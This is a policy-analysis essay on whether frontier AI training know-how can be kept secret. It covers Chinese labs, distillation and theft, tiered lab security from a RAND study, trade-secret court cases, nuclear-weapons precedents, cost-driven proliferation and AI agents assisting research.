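Location may also help the know-how spread. About 63% of the Chinese adverts listed Beijing, and 93% listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. The Chinese jobs are less concentrated than those in America, where San Francisco alone had about 85% of the leading laboratories' openings. But Lambert found that rival laboratories in Beijing were a short walk or taxi ride apart, so the casual conversations that Wang described in San Francisco could easily happen there too.

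### Skill, copying or theft?

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, addressed this dispute in her written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026). She agreed that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation. Anthropic's complaints against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax covered more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts.

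But Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, since it shortens only some stages of the work. She called Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and said it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress came only from theft.

Toner said that several factors, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much as distillation, though she didn't rank them. She pointed out that researchers who change jobs often carry algorithmic secrets to other companies and countries. She also described security failures, including a 2023 intrusion in which someone took information from OpenAI's internal discussions about how it develops its technology.

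Leopold Aschenbrenner gave theft much more weight. In his 2024 essays he argued that China's most likely way to stay competitive was probably to steal the algorithmic secrets that American laboratories were failing to protect. If he was right, we might never see the evidence, since a successful spy leaves few traces and a company has little reason to announce a theft.

No known case connects stolen secrets to a particular Chinese model, however. The one conviction Toner cited involved a Google employee, and much of what he took concerned chips. DeepSeek has also published methods that Ho credits to its own researchers, including the memory-saving attention in its May 2024 model. Stolen files wouldn't explain those methods, though they could have helped the company in other ways.

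Chinese laboratories use much of their compute for experiments, which is evidence against their having stolen complete recipes. Some told the visitors that they use three chips for research for every one for pretraining and one for post-training. Others said research took about half their compute. The laboratories could still be using stolen ideas as a starting point for their experiments.

Published research and the team's own practice explain more of DeepSeek's know-how up to R1 than distillation, returning researchers or theft do, because we can follow the practice from one model to the next. The mix could be different for later models and for companies that started later. A company that began after DeepSeek could work from DeepSeek's papers and weights and distil much better American models.

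Blocking distillation or theft might slow these companies down, but it wouldn't remove what their engineers have learned from several generations of models.

### What Chinese developers say is holding them back

The people the visitors met mostly complained about a shortage of chips, not of know-how. Lambert found that every laboratory wanted more Nvidia chips and thought the shortage limited its progress. When the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, "their jaws literally dropped", according to Interconnected. Blaming chips is also convenient, since it supports the case for looser American export controls and doesn't reflect badly on anyone's staff.

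The researchers also complained to Lambert that they could buy only fairly poor training data in China, so they often built their own reinforcement-learning environments. This takes up their time, but more of them learn how to build an environment as a result. Some leaders doubted that their laboratories would soon produce more of the original ideas that start new fields, because that would require changes to Chinese education and to the way researchers are rewarded. The commenter who worked at one of the laboratories also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence.

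Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with American AI may be widening, and whether he is right may also depend on chips. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho expected that the difference in compute could grow as American companies build data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. Chinese laboratories may therefore fall further behind even as they continue to gain engineers who know how to train a large model.

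## Can a laboratory keep its methods secret?

A laboratory can probably keep a method secret for some months. Keeping it secret for years would take restrictions more like a weapons programme's than a software company's.

If about 15 people at a laboratory can direct a whole training run, as the central estimate assumed, the laboratory can check each one's background and notice unusual behaviour. But rivals can find their names in author lists and the press, and each of them knows enough to be worth a very large offer. The laboratory can't watch 400 component specialists as closely, and it is more likely that one of them will talk, but that person may know only one part of the methods.

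Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of passing it to an outsider in a given year. This figure is invented. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is 14% for 30 people and 87% for 400. If the laboratory divides its secrets into ten parts and gives each part to a different group of 40 people, the chance that something leaks is still 87%. But each part has only an 18% chance of leaking, and the chance that all ten leak in the same year is about one in 25 million. In this example, dividing the secrets doesn't make a leak less likely, but each leak reveals at most one of the ten parts.

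A laboratory could divide knowledge among its specialists, but the people who direct training runs need to know how the parts work together. Even if it vetted these few leaders closely, they would still be the people rivals most wanted to hire.

### How well can a given method be protected?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier RAND framework for guarding model weights (a model's trained parameters) to the methods used to produce them. The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts rated how feasible it would be for attackers of different strengths to obtain a laboratory's methods, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or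 too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Most of the experts worked in security. Four were listed under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human intelligence (spying through people). Only one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The study is therefore a better guide to which defences might stop a spy than to how they would affect research. Its ratings are expert judgements, and nobody tested the defences for the study.

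Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect, or how long it is worth protecting.

| Property | Harder to protect | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A trick that someone can explain in a few sentences | A pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | Only a small research team uses it |
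| Medium | It exists in code, documents and people's memories | It exists in one form and one place |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from the product | It leaves no visible sign in the product |
| Shelf life | It stays valuable for years | Rivals will overtake or rediscover it within weeks |

QK-Norm, which rescued Marin's training run, would be very hard to protect by this standard because an engineer could explain it in a short conversation. OpenAI's first reasoning model did badly on observability because anyone who used it could tell that it worked through problems at length. A recipe like the one for the largest K2-Horizon model contains much more information, but it exists in code, documents and the memories of the people who wrote it, and each needs its own protection. For that reason, the researchers didn't match particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

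Researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could be short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A thief must also be able to use what they have taken. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model immediately. An insight can improve several generations of models, but only for a developer with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Because few people know how to train large models, a laboratory has some protection even after a leak, but this protection weakens as more people elsewhere learn. A thief who can't use an insight may also sell it to someone who can.

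### Five levels of protection

The researchers propose five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below it, and includes all of that level's measures.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | How the laboratory divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | It doesn't |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
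| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | Formal compartments, with access lists and monitoring |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

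Compartmentalization, or giving each employee only the information needed for the job, is central to the framework. A laboratory can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are in employees' laptops, messages and memories. The laboratory can only reduce the number of places that hold these insights and the number of people who know all of them. The experts largely agreed on this, and also that disloyal or careless employees are among the main risks.

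The earlier calculation about departing staff also favoured limiting how many people know each part. Strict separation, with nobody knowing more than one of the ten parts, would mostly hinder deliberate recruitment, because a rival would need to hire at least ten people instead of four well-chosen ones. It would do little to prevent leaks through random departures, since it would take 27 leavers instead of 26 to have an even chance of covering all ten parts.

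Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good security practice, and the researchers think many developers may already meet them. At level 3 a laboratory screens new staff, looks for unusual behaviour on its systems and bans personal devices from AI research. Defence contractors already work under similar rules. Level 4 adds limits on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish or post, and a duty to report relationships. Staff also have to take holidays, partly because irregularities can surface when the usual person is away. At level 5 everyone works on site, where there are living quarters, and needs something like a government security clearance. Building the facilities and vetting the staff could take years, and a company might need government help to do it.

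### One question about a recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has developed a recipe that needs far less compute than competitors use to reach the same capability. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide which data to prioritise.

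If the company does not divide up its information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr Chen saves a copy on her laptop. Nobody could later work out how many copies exist. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and keeps documents in one place, but any logged-in employee can read them, so Dr Chen still reads the whole recipe.

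At level 2 she can't open the training team's files. Her manager asks the head of that team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The system relies on the team head to judge correctly what she needs.

At level 3 the teams have codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. An ALPINE researcher sends SUMMIT a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques. The company's system logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. An employee who tried to collect material from many compartments would set off many such alerts.

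At level 4, two authorised people have to approve her request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique marker, so the company can trace it if it turns up elsewhere, and software restricts the export of anything she writes from it. Each team has its own encryption keys, so someone who broke into the data team's systems would learn nothing more about the recipe.

At level 5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who the training researchers are. She sends her request through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it across on a storage device under a two-person rule and wipe the device afterwards.

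From level 2 upwards, Dr Chen gets much the same summary, so the biggest reduction in what she knows comes from an easy change in habits. The later levels mainly guard against someone who breaks in or abuses their access. This suggests that a laboratory could get much of the benefit of dividing its knowledge without separate buildings, at least if it is worried about departing employees rather than foreign intelligence agencies.

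The example also assumes that one answer would give her what she needs. If the summary showed that efficiency fell sharply when the data contained more code, she would want to know why. Finding out might take another message at level 2, but it would mean repeating the whole procedure at level 5.

### The price in research speed

Training problems often involve work that a compartmentalized laboratory would divide between teams. Marin's engineers traced a strange shift in their training loss to the way they had shuffled the data. In a strictly divided laboratory, the people watching the loss might not know how the data was shuffled. A team that saw only part of the system might never have thought of the unpopular theory that explained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 bug.

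Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 to fundamentally change how a company works. They say the rule that nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They don't estimate how much the levels would slow research.

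The experts argued most about measures that would reduce productivity. They generally didn't dispute the need for strong security or the lost productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular organisation. The workshop listed only one participant under AI research, so it was poorly placed to settle this.

Strict rules could also drive people away. Zeki's researchers suspected that DeepMind's limits on publishing had already done so, and limits on travel and social media might have a similar effect. Anyone who left would take some know-how to their next employer.

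In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory might lose out if it alone accepted a 10% slowdown to keep its methods secret. But he argues that the United States would gain if every laboratory did so, because slower progress that stays secret is worth more than faster progress that China steals at once.

His argument depends on how a rival keeps up. Suppose a rival copies everything and stays *L* months behind. Security measures cut the leader's speed to a fraction *r* of its old pace and delay copying by another *d* months. The rival is then *r*(*L* + *d*) months behind, measured at the leader's old pace, so the lead grows if *r*(*L* + *d*) is greater than *L*. With a six-month lag and a 10% slowdown, the lead grows if the measures delay copying by more than about three weeks. If they halved the leader's speed, the delay would have to be more than six months.

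A rival that makes its own discoveries would instead benefit from the slowdown. A 10% slowdown would let it gain more than a month on the leader each year, no matter what the leader kept secret. A laboratory that worries mainly about an equally inventive competitor therefore has a good reason to avoid the stricter levels, even if Aschenbrenner is right about the country as a whole.

### Can a few dozen people keep a secret?

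Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories can defend these secrets because probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet those people, limit what each knows of the others' work and monitor them closely. He compares the laboratories with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their secrets even though several people at such firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thinks AI companies could do much better against ordinary industrial espionage by copying these firms, but would need the government's help against a determined state.

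RAND's findings partly support him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that laboratories can greatly reduce the risk, mainly by dividing knowledge among staff. But they note that many techniques have to reach engineers and support staff before a company can use them. Perhaps 30 people know about a breakthrough in the month of its discovery, but several hundred may be able to read it once it is part of the main training code. "Dozens" might therefore be right only soon after a discovery, unless the company also restricts access to the code.

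The comparison with trading firms also has weaknesses. An AI company releases a product that rivals can query millions of times, whereas a trading firm doesn't sell its method to the public. Trading firms outside California can also enforce non-compete agreements.

Departures are a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's argument than spies. Suppose 30 people know a secret, a tenth of them leave each year, and three in five of those who leave join rivals. The chance that at least one joins a rival within six months is about 60%, even if all 30 are loyal to their country and could pass any background check. Aschenbrenner's list of measures for the most extreme security includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which an ordinary employer in California can't impose.

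Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated that inside information gave about two and a half months of foresight, and he doubts that the companies have many lasting secrets to protect. But OpenAI was still keeping o1 secret when Aschenbrenner complained that the laboratories had almost no background checks or internal barriers. Secrets can evidently last for months under fairly weak security. Stricter security would add only the time between when a method would have leaked and when rivals would have found it themselves.

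Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that better algorithms roughly triple the value of compute each year, so a tenfold advantage would require about two years of progress that no rival had learned of or rediscovered, and a hundredfold advantage about four. At the same rate, a six-month lead is worth about 1.8 times as much compute, which is far below his estimate but still valuable to a company spending billions of dollars on chips.

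The short lags measured in 2026 don't settle the dispute. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He could attribute the short lags to such leaks, while Shlegeris could say that there was little to leak. Aschenbrenner's view would look stronger if a laboratory moved to something like level 3 and rivals then took much longer to match its new methods, while their access to chips and to its products stayed the same.

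### What the courts have protected

Recent American cases suggest that laws against stealing secrets work best when someone has taken files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

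Ding had founded a company in China while he still worked at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The difficulty of building a TEA laser from written instructions suggests that this may have been overconfident.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, which an FBI official had called the first on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts, although he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft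 Trial*.

Each of those counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge said did not fully reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding also has to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). In October, while he was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

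The case offers little guidance on how to protect a training method. Ding took bulky documents about infrastructure, and prosecutors could show a jury what he had copied and when, but a researcher who leaves with a few lines of code in memory takes nothing that an investigator can find.

xAI had less success when it sued a competitor. It accused OpenAI in September 2025 of stealing its trade secrets, a month after suing one of its own former employees, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. It claimed that former staff had taken source code and other confidential information with them to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she said, as quoted by NC Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at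 around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

xAI rewrote its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed it again, this time without allowing another attempt. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). She also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

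The ruling doesn't allow employees to reveal trade secrets, and a former employer can still sue them personally. But it makes the company that hires them hard to hold liable, even if that company questions them about their previous job. A laboratory would have a stronger case if it could prove that a rival had asked for its files, though an insight that can be passed on in conversation is unlikely to leave such proof.

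## Does scarce know-how limit who can build frontier AI?

Even with leaked methods and plenty of money and chips, a government or company might fail to build a frontier model because it couldn't find or train people who can use them. So far, a shortage of people seems to have delayed newcomers but not kept them out. Developers in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have all trained large models, as has a food delivery company in China. But most of these developers are some way behind the frontier, and a group that can't recruit openly might find the shortage much harder to overcome.

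Nuclear weapons offer the best-documented comparison, because several countries tried to copy a technology that its inventors wanted to keep to themselves.

### The nuclear precedent

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons designers rely partly on skill and judgement that nobody has written down. If design and testing stopped for perhaps two generations, those skills could die out, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, even with the old diagrams.

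Their evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By the spring of 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, telling him that a bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of them were there because the laboratory had decided to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

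MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and some of the world's fastest computers, but they said the programs left out important physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up.

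One interviewee thought the United States had about 50 good nuclear weapon designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about 70. These numbers are as small as the recruiters' estimates for AI, and they also changed when others repeated them. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), written for the CIA's journal, says there were only 50 even at the height of the Cold War. But these designers depended on thousands of other people, including machinists with tacit skills of their own.

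The last piece of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the American weapon. The Soviet team decided to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When Yuli Khariton, the Soviet team's leader, asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

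More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which was better than having documents. They wrote a manual from memory, as an AI researcher might after changing employers. But each knew only part of the work. Britain first planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British took five years and ended up changing the design they had meant to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to make it work.

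### How strong is the nuclear evidence?

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged several weaknesses in this argument. The designers they interviewed had reason to exaggerate the role of judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which threatened their work. But the minority who favoured a ban also said that judgement mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The time each country took to build a bomb is also hard to interpret, because it includes the years spent producing uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered whether the physicists of 1943 had simply lacked engineering knowledge that other people could have written down. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but only tentatively, because historians had not focused on the question.

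The success of the copying countries is a bigger problem. Their first tests all seem to have worked. Livermore, an American laboratory set up in 1952, could read whatever Los Alamos had written, yet its first two tests produced far smaller explosions than planned. The first left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core instead of copying Los Alamos. AI laboratories show a similar pattern. OpenAI's experienced engineers had great trouble with GPT-4.5, which was new, while small start-ups matched older models quickly.

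Three of the four later countries also moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States did. The later countries knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the step depended less on tacit knowledge.

Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a nuclear weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He called this lack a "show slower". A country with money, time and a civilian nuclear industry is hard to stop if it makes the bomb a priority, as North Korea demonstrated. He thought the delay was still useful because it gave diplomats and others time to act.

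In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories tried to avoid losing knowledge by videotaping interviews with retired designers, recording details that the blueprints left out (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Gusterson (2005) described the remaining designers training a new generation on simulations because they could no longer conduct nuclear tests. AI know-how is not in this danger while companies keep training models, so the nuclear case is more useful as evidence of how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire than of how easily people lose it.

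### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers can copy much of what bomb-makers had to build. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, someone who steals a model's weights can spread copies across the internet, but nobody can copy a stolen centrifuge or a lump of uranium ore. Training code can also be copied. An AI engineer with the right code, data and chips can start the same training run, whereas a Soviet engineer with a perfect diagram of a bomb still had to learn to cast the explosives.

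Published material is more useful for building AI models than for building nuclear weapons. An open AI release such as Olmo 3 includes the code, the data and the logs of the training run. People also published a great deal about nuclear weapons, but those publications described a device and left readers to make it. By the late 1980s, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed hydrogen bomb design in detail, and American students had sketched roughly feasible atomic bombs from unclassified documents.

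AI tests are also cheaper and more informative than nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion destroys the nearest instruments, and designers couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them without stopping the device from working. An AI engineer can record the loss at every step, and can stop a run and go back to an earlier copy of the model, as the K2 Team did 40 times in one run. The largest runs still cost too much to repeat freely, so engineers have to trust predictions from smaller ones, which makes their position a little more like the bomb designers'.

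*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with other dangerous technologies, says that a nuclear programme costs billions of dollars while frontier AI development costs hundreds of millions. The AI figure now looks low, since xAI raised $12 billion before it had a frontier model. The comparison works better for capabilities first reached a few years ago, which get cheaper to reproduce even as the frontier gets more expensive. The paper also says that developers can train models covertly, which is plausible for a modest run but much less so for one that needs 100,000 chips.

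*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) concludes that climate change is a better metaphor for AI than the nuclear bomb, because AI capabilities spread gradually through the separate choices of many people and organisations. But the bomb may still be the better comparison for frontier AI, because only a few developers can afford the chips, just as only a few countries could produce plutonium.

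In both cases, having the scarce material isn't enough. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment from Western companies and had ample computing power, but it had no bomb by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981. Meta had as many chips as xAI but produced a disappointing model with them. It recovered within about a year, though, and Lambert estimated that many Chinese newcomers came close to the best open models within six months. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay a well-funded AI developer by months, whereas it delayed a bomb programme by years.

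### How falling costs let more people in

If scarce know-how only causes delay, the important questions are how long the delay lasts and who is still waiting at the end. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) offers a framework for these questions. It uses "counterproliferation" to mean keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from people or governments that can't be trusted with them.

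In the framework, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The authorities are prepared to let only some of them have it, so they must keep out more actors, and enforcement takes more work. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

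As an example with invented numbers, suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce when it first appears, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Ten actors value the capability at $1 billion or more, 100 value it at $100 million or more, and so on in proportion. The authorities accept the first ten. After *t* years, 10 × 3^*t* actors value the capability at no less than it costs to reproduce, and the authorities have to keep out all but ten of them.

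If officials must watch each actor separately, the cost of enforcement grows in proportion to the number of actors. A method that covers many actors at once, such as rules for a few large cloud companies, might cost much less for each extra actor. The last column of the table assumes that the cost of such a method grows with the square root of the number of actors. Both methods cost 20 units for the first 20 actors.

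| Years since the capability appeared | Cost of reproducing it | Actors who want it at that cost | Actors to keep out | Enforcement cost, watching each actor | Enforcement cost, square-root case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $333 million | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $111 million | 90 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | $37 million | 270 | 260 | 260 | 72 |
| 4 | $12 million | 810 | 800 | 800 | 126 |

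If the authorities can afford 80 units, the first method fails after two years and the second fails a little over a year later. More generally, Sytsma argues that controls last longer if enforcement costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

If export controls double the cost for everyone, the price in the second year is $222 million instead of $111 million, and 45 actors want the capability at that price instead of 90. The 45 who drop out are those who valued it least. The ten who valued it at $1 billion still want it. Because costs keep falling, each actor finds the capability worth buying about seven and a half months later than it otherwise would.

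Sytsma therefore treats such controls as a way to gain time. He recommends using that time to build defences and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since those may stay scarce after the models become easy to get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already suggested that control over chips might have more influence on when and to whom a capability becomes available than on whether it does.

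### Know-how as part of the price

In this framework, the spread of knowledge is one factor that lowers costs. Another useful question is how much more a newcomer would spend because it lacks know-how.

Much of the extra cost is wasted compute. Suppose an inexperienced team needs three times as much compute as an experienced one, because of failed runs and experiments that the other team could skip. In the example above, costs fall to a third each year, so the newcomer would be one year late. A team that needed nine times as much would be two years late. Nobody has measured this multiple, but it's probably larger for a new method than for one with public code and logs.

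Money can reduce the waste by paying for people who can direct a run. Fifteen of them, at $10 million a year each, would cost $150 million a year, less than 2% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. Those salaries are a minor expense next to the chips for a company competing at the frontier, but far too much for someone trying to reproduce an older capability for $37 million. The smaller project doesn't need such a team, though. Hugging Face's engineers guessed that two or three good people could now handle the main pretraining work on a model like Llama 3.

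Some organizations can't hire experienced researchers at any salary. A government under sanctions may have to train its own researchers, as DeepSeek largely did, and that takes chips and practice as well as salaries. DeepSeek learned quickly, but it started with capable engineers and a great deal of compute. A terrorist group or criminal gang has neither, and a lack of money and chips would usually limit it long before a shortage of experienced researchers became its main problem.

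A shortage of skilled people doesn't prevent a rich state or a large company from building a good model, though it can keep them a year or more behind and make their first attempts expensive. The shortage matters more at the frontier, where there is no public method to follow and the leading developers employ most of the people who have run the largest projects.

### Using a model without knowing how to build one

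Most people who want an AI capability don't need to build a model. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that users can inspect, change and run open-weight models. Doing so requires hardware and ordinary software skills, but none of the know-how that went into pretraining.

In 2023, *Artificial Influence* estimated that OpenAI had probably spent millions of dollars training GPT-3, while anyone could run an open model of that size on rented chips for less than $20 an hour. Prices and models have changed since then, but training a model still costs far more than using it for a few hours.

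Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a recent example of how much people can get this way. Francis (2026) wrote in the magazine Palladium that it performed similarly to Anthropic's Fable model on benchmarks. Moonshot published K3's weights a week after Anthropic made Fable public again following a US government restriction. Benchmark scores can overstate how good followers' models are, but even a model several months behind Fable gives its users abilities that nobody had a year or two earlier.

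In the invented example, publishing the weights in the first year would make most of the table irrelevant. The cost of getting the capability would drop from $333 million to the price of running the model, and officials would have no practical way to keep it from the hundreds of actors who want it at that price. Know-how would still limit who could make such a model, but one developer publishing its weights would be enough to supply everyone else.

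Users of open models can adapt them by fine-tuning, which takes much less skill than pretraining, but they can't easily produce a successor. If Moonshot and other open-weight developers stopped publishing weights, users would keep the last version and fall further behind each month. That might be a good reason for a government that relies on open models for public services to pay for a national team, even if the team's own models are worse.

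Distillation takes some skill, but less than building a model unaided. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum in April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, to distil American frontier models. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill aimed at the practice. Such measures could make copying more expensive, but they wouldn't affect weights that developers choose to publish.

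### Can AI systems hold the know-how?

People have often built a difficult skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies built machines that carried out the procedure, and scientists only had to learn to use them. AI agents might do something similar for model training, and unlike a PCR machine, they can also write new code and interpret results.

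Some of this is already happening inside the companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of the skill has moved from engineers to Claude, because an engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write and rejects the bad attempts still uses her own judgement.

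Anthropic's other figure comes closer to measuring that judgement. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, which may overrate Claude's work, and it benefits from a high number because it sells AI agents. The rise is large enough that something has probably changed, but outsiders can't check how much.

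OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that its systems had reached the level of an "automated research intern", which it defines as able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The systems therefore seem more like help for a component specialist than a substitute for someone who can direct a training run.

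An independent test also found that agents did better at engineering than at research judgement, the part of the work that is hardest to write down. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one test with an OpenAI model had a similar result. Two cases are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since July.

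### Would capable agents help newcomers or leaders?

If companies sell capable agents, newcomers can get some of the know-how from them. In the earlier calculation about departing employees, 20 random leavers had a 27% chance of knowing all ten parts of a recipe between them. If an agent could supply six of the parts, the chance that the leavers knew the other four would be 60%. A start-up could then manage with fewer experienced people, and a country with chips but few specialists could start sooner.

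An agent would be less helpful with secret methods. A model trained on public papers and code would know public methods very well, but not how OpenAI selects its data. A laboratory that trained an agent on its own internal code might unintentionally pass some of its methods on to customers. If an agent's weights contain research skill, stealing them also becomes more dangerous. Until now, a thief who stole a model would have gained its capabilities but still needed people to build the next one. A stolen agent that could do much of the research would replace some of those people.

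A company could also keep its best agents to itself. Suppose they make its research 20% faster and its rivals have nothing comparable. A rival that makes its own discoveries would fall behind by another 2.4 months' worth of its own work each year. A rival that copies every advance four months later would stay four months behind, but the leader would make 4.8 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, up from 4. That gap would not widen again unless the agents sped up research even more.

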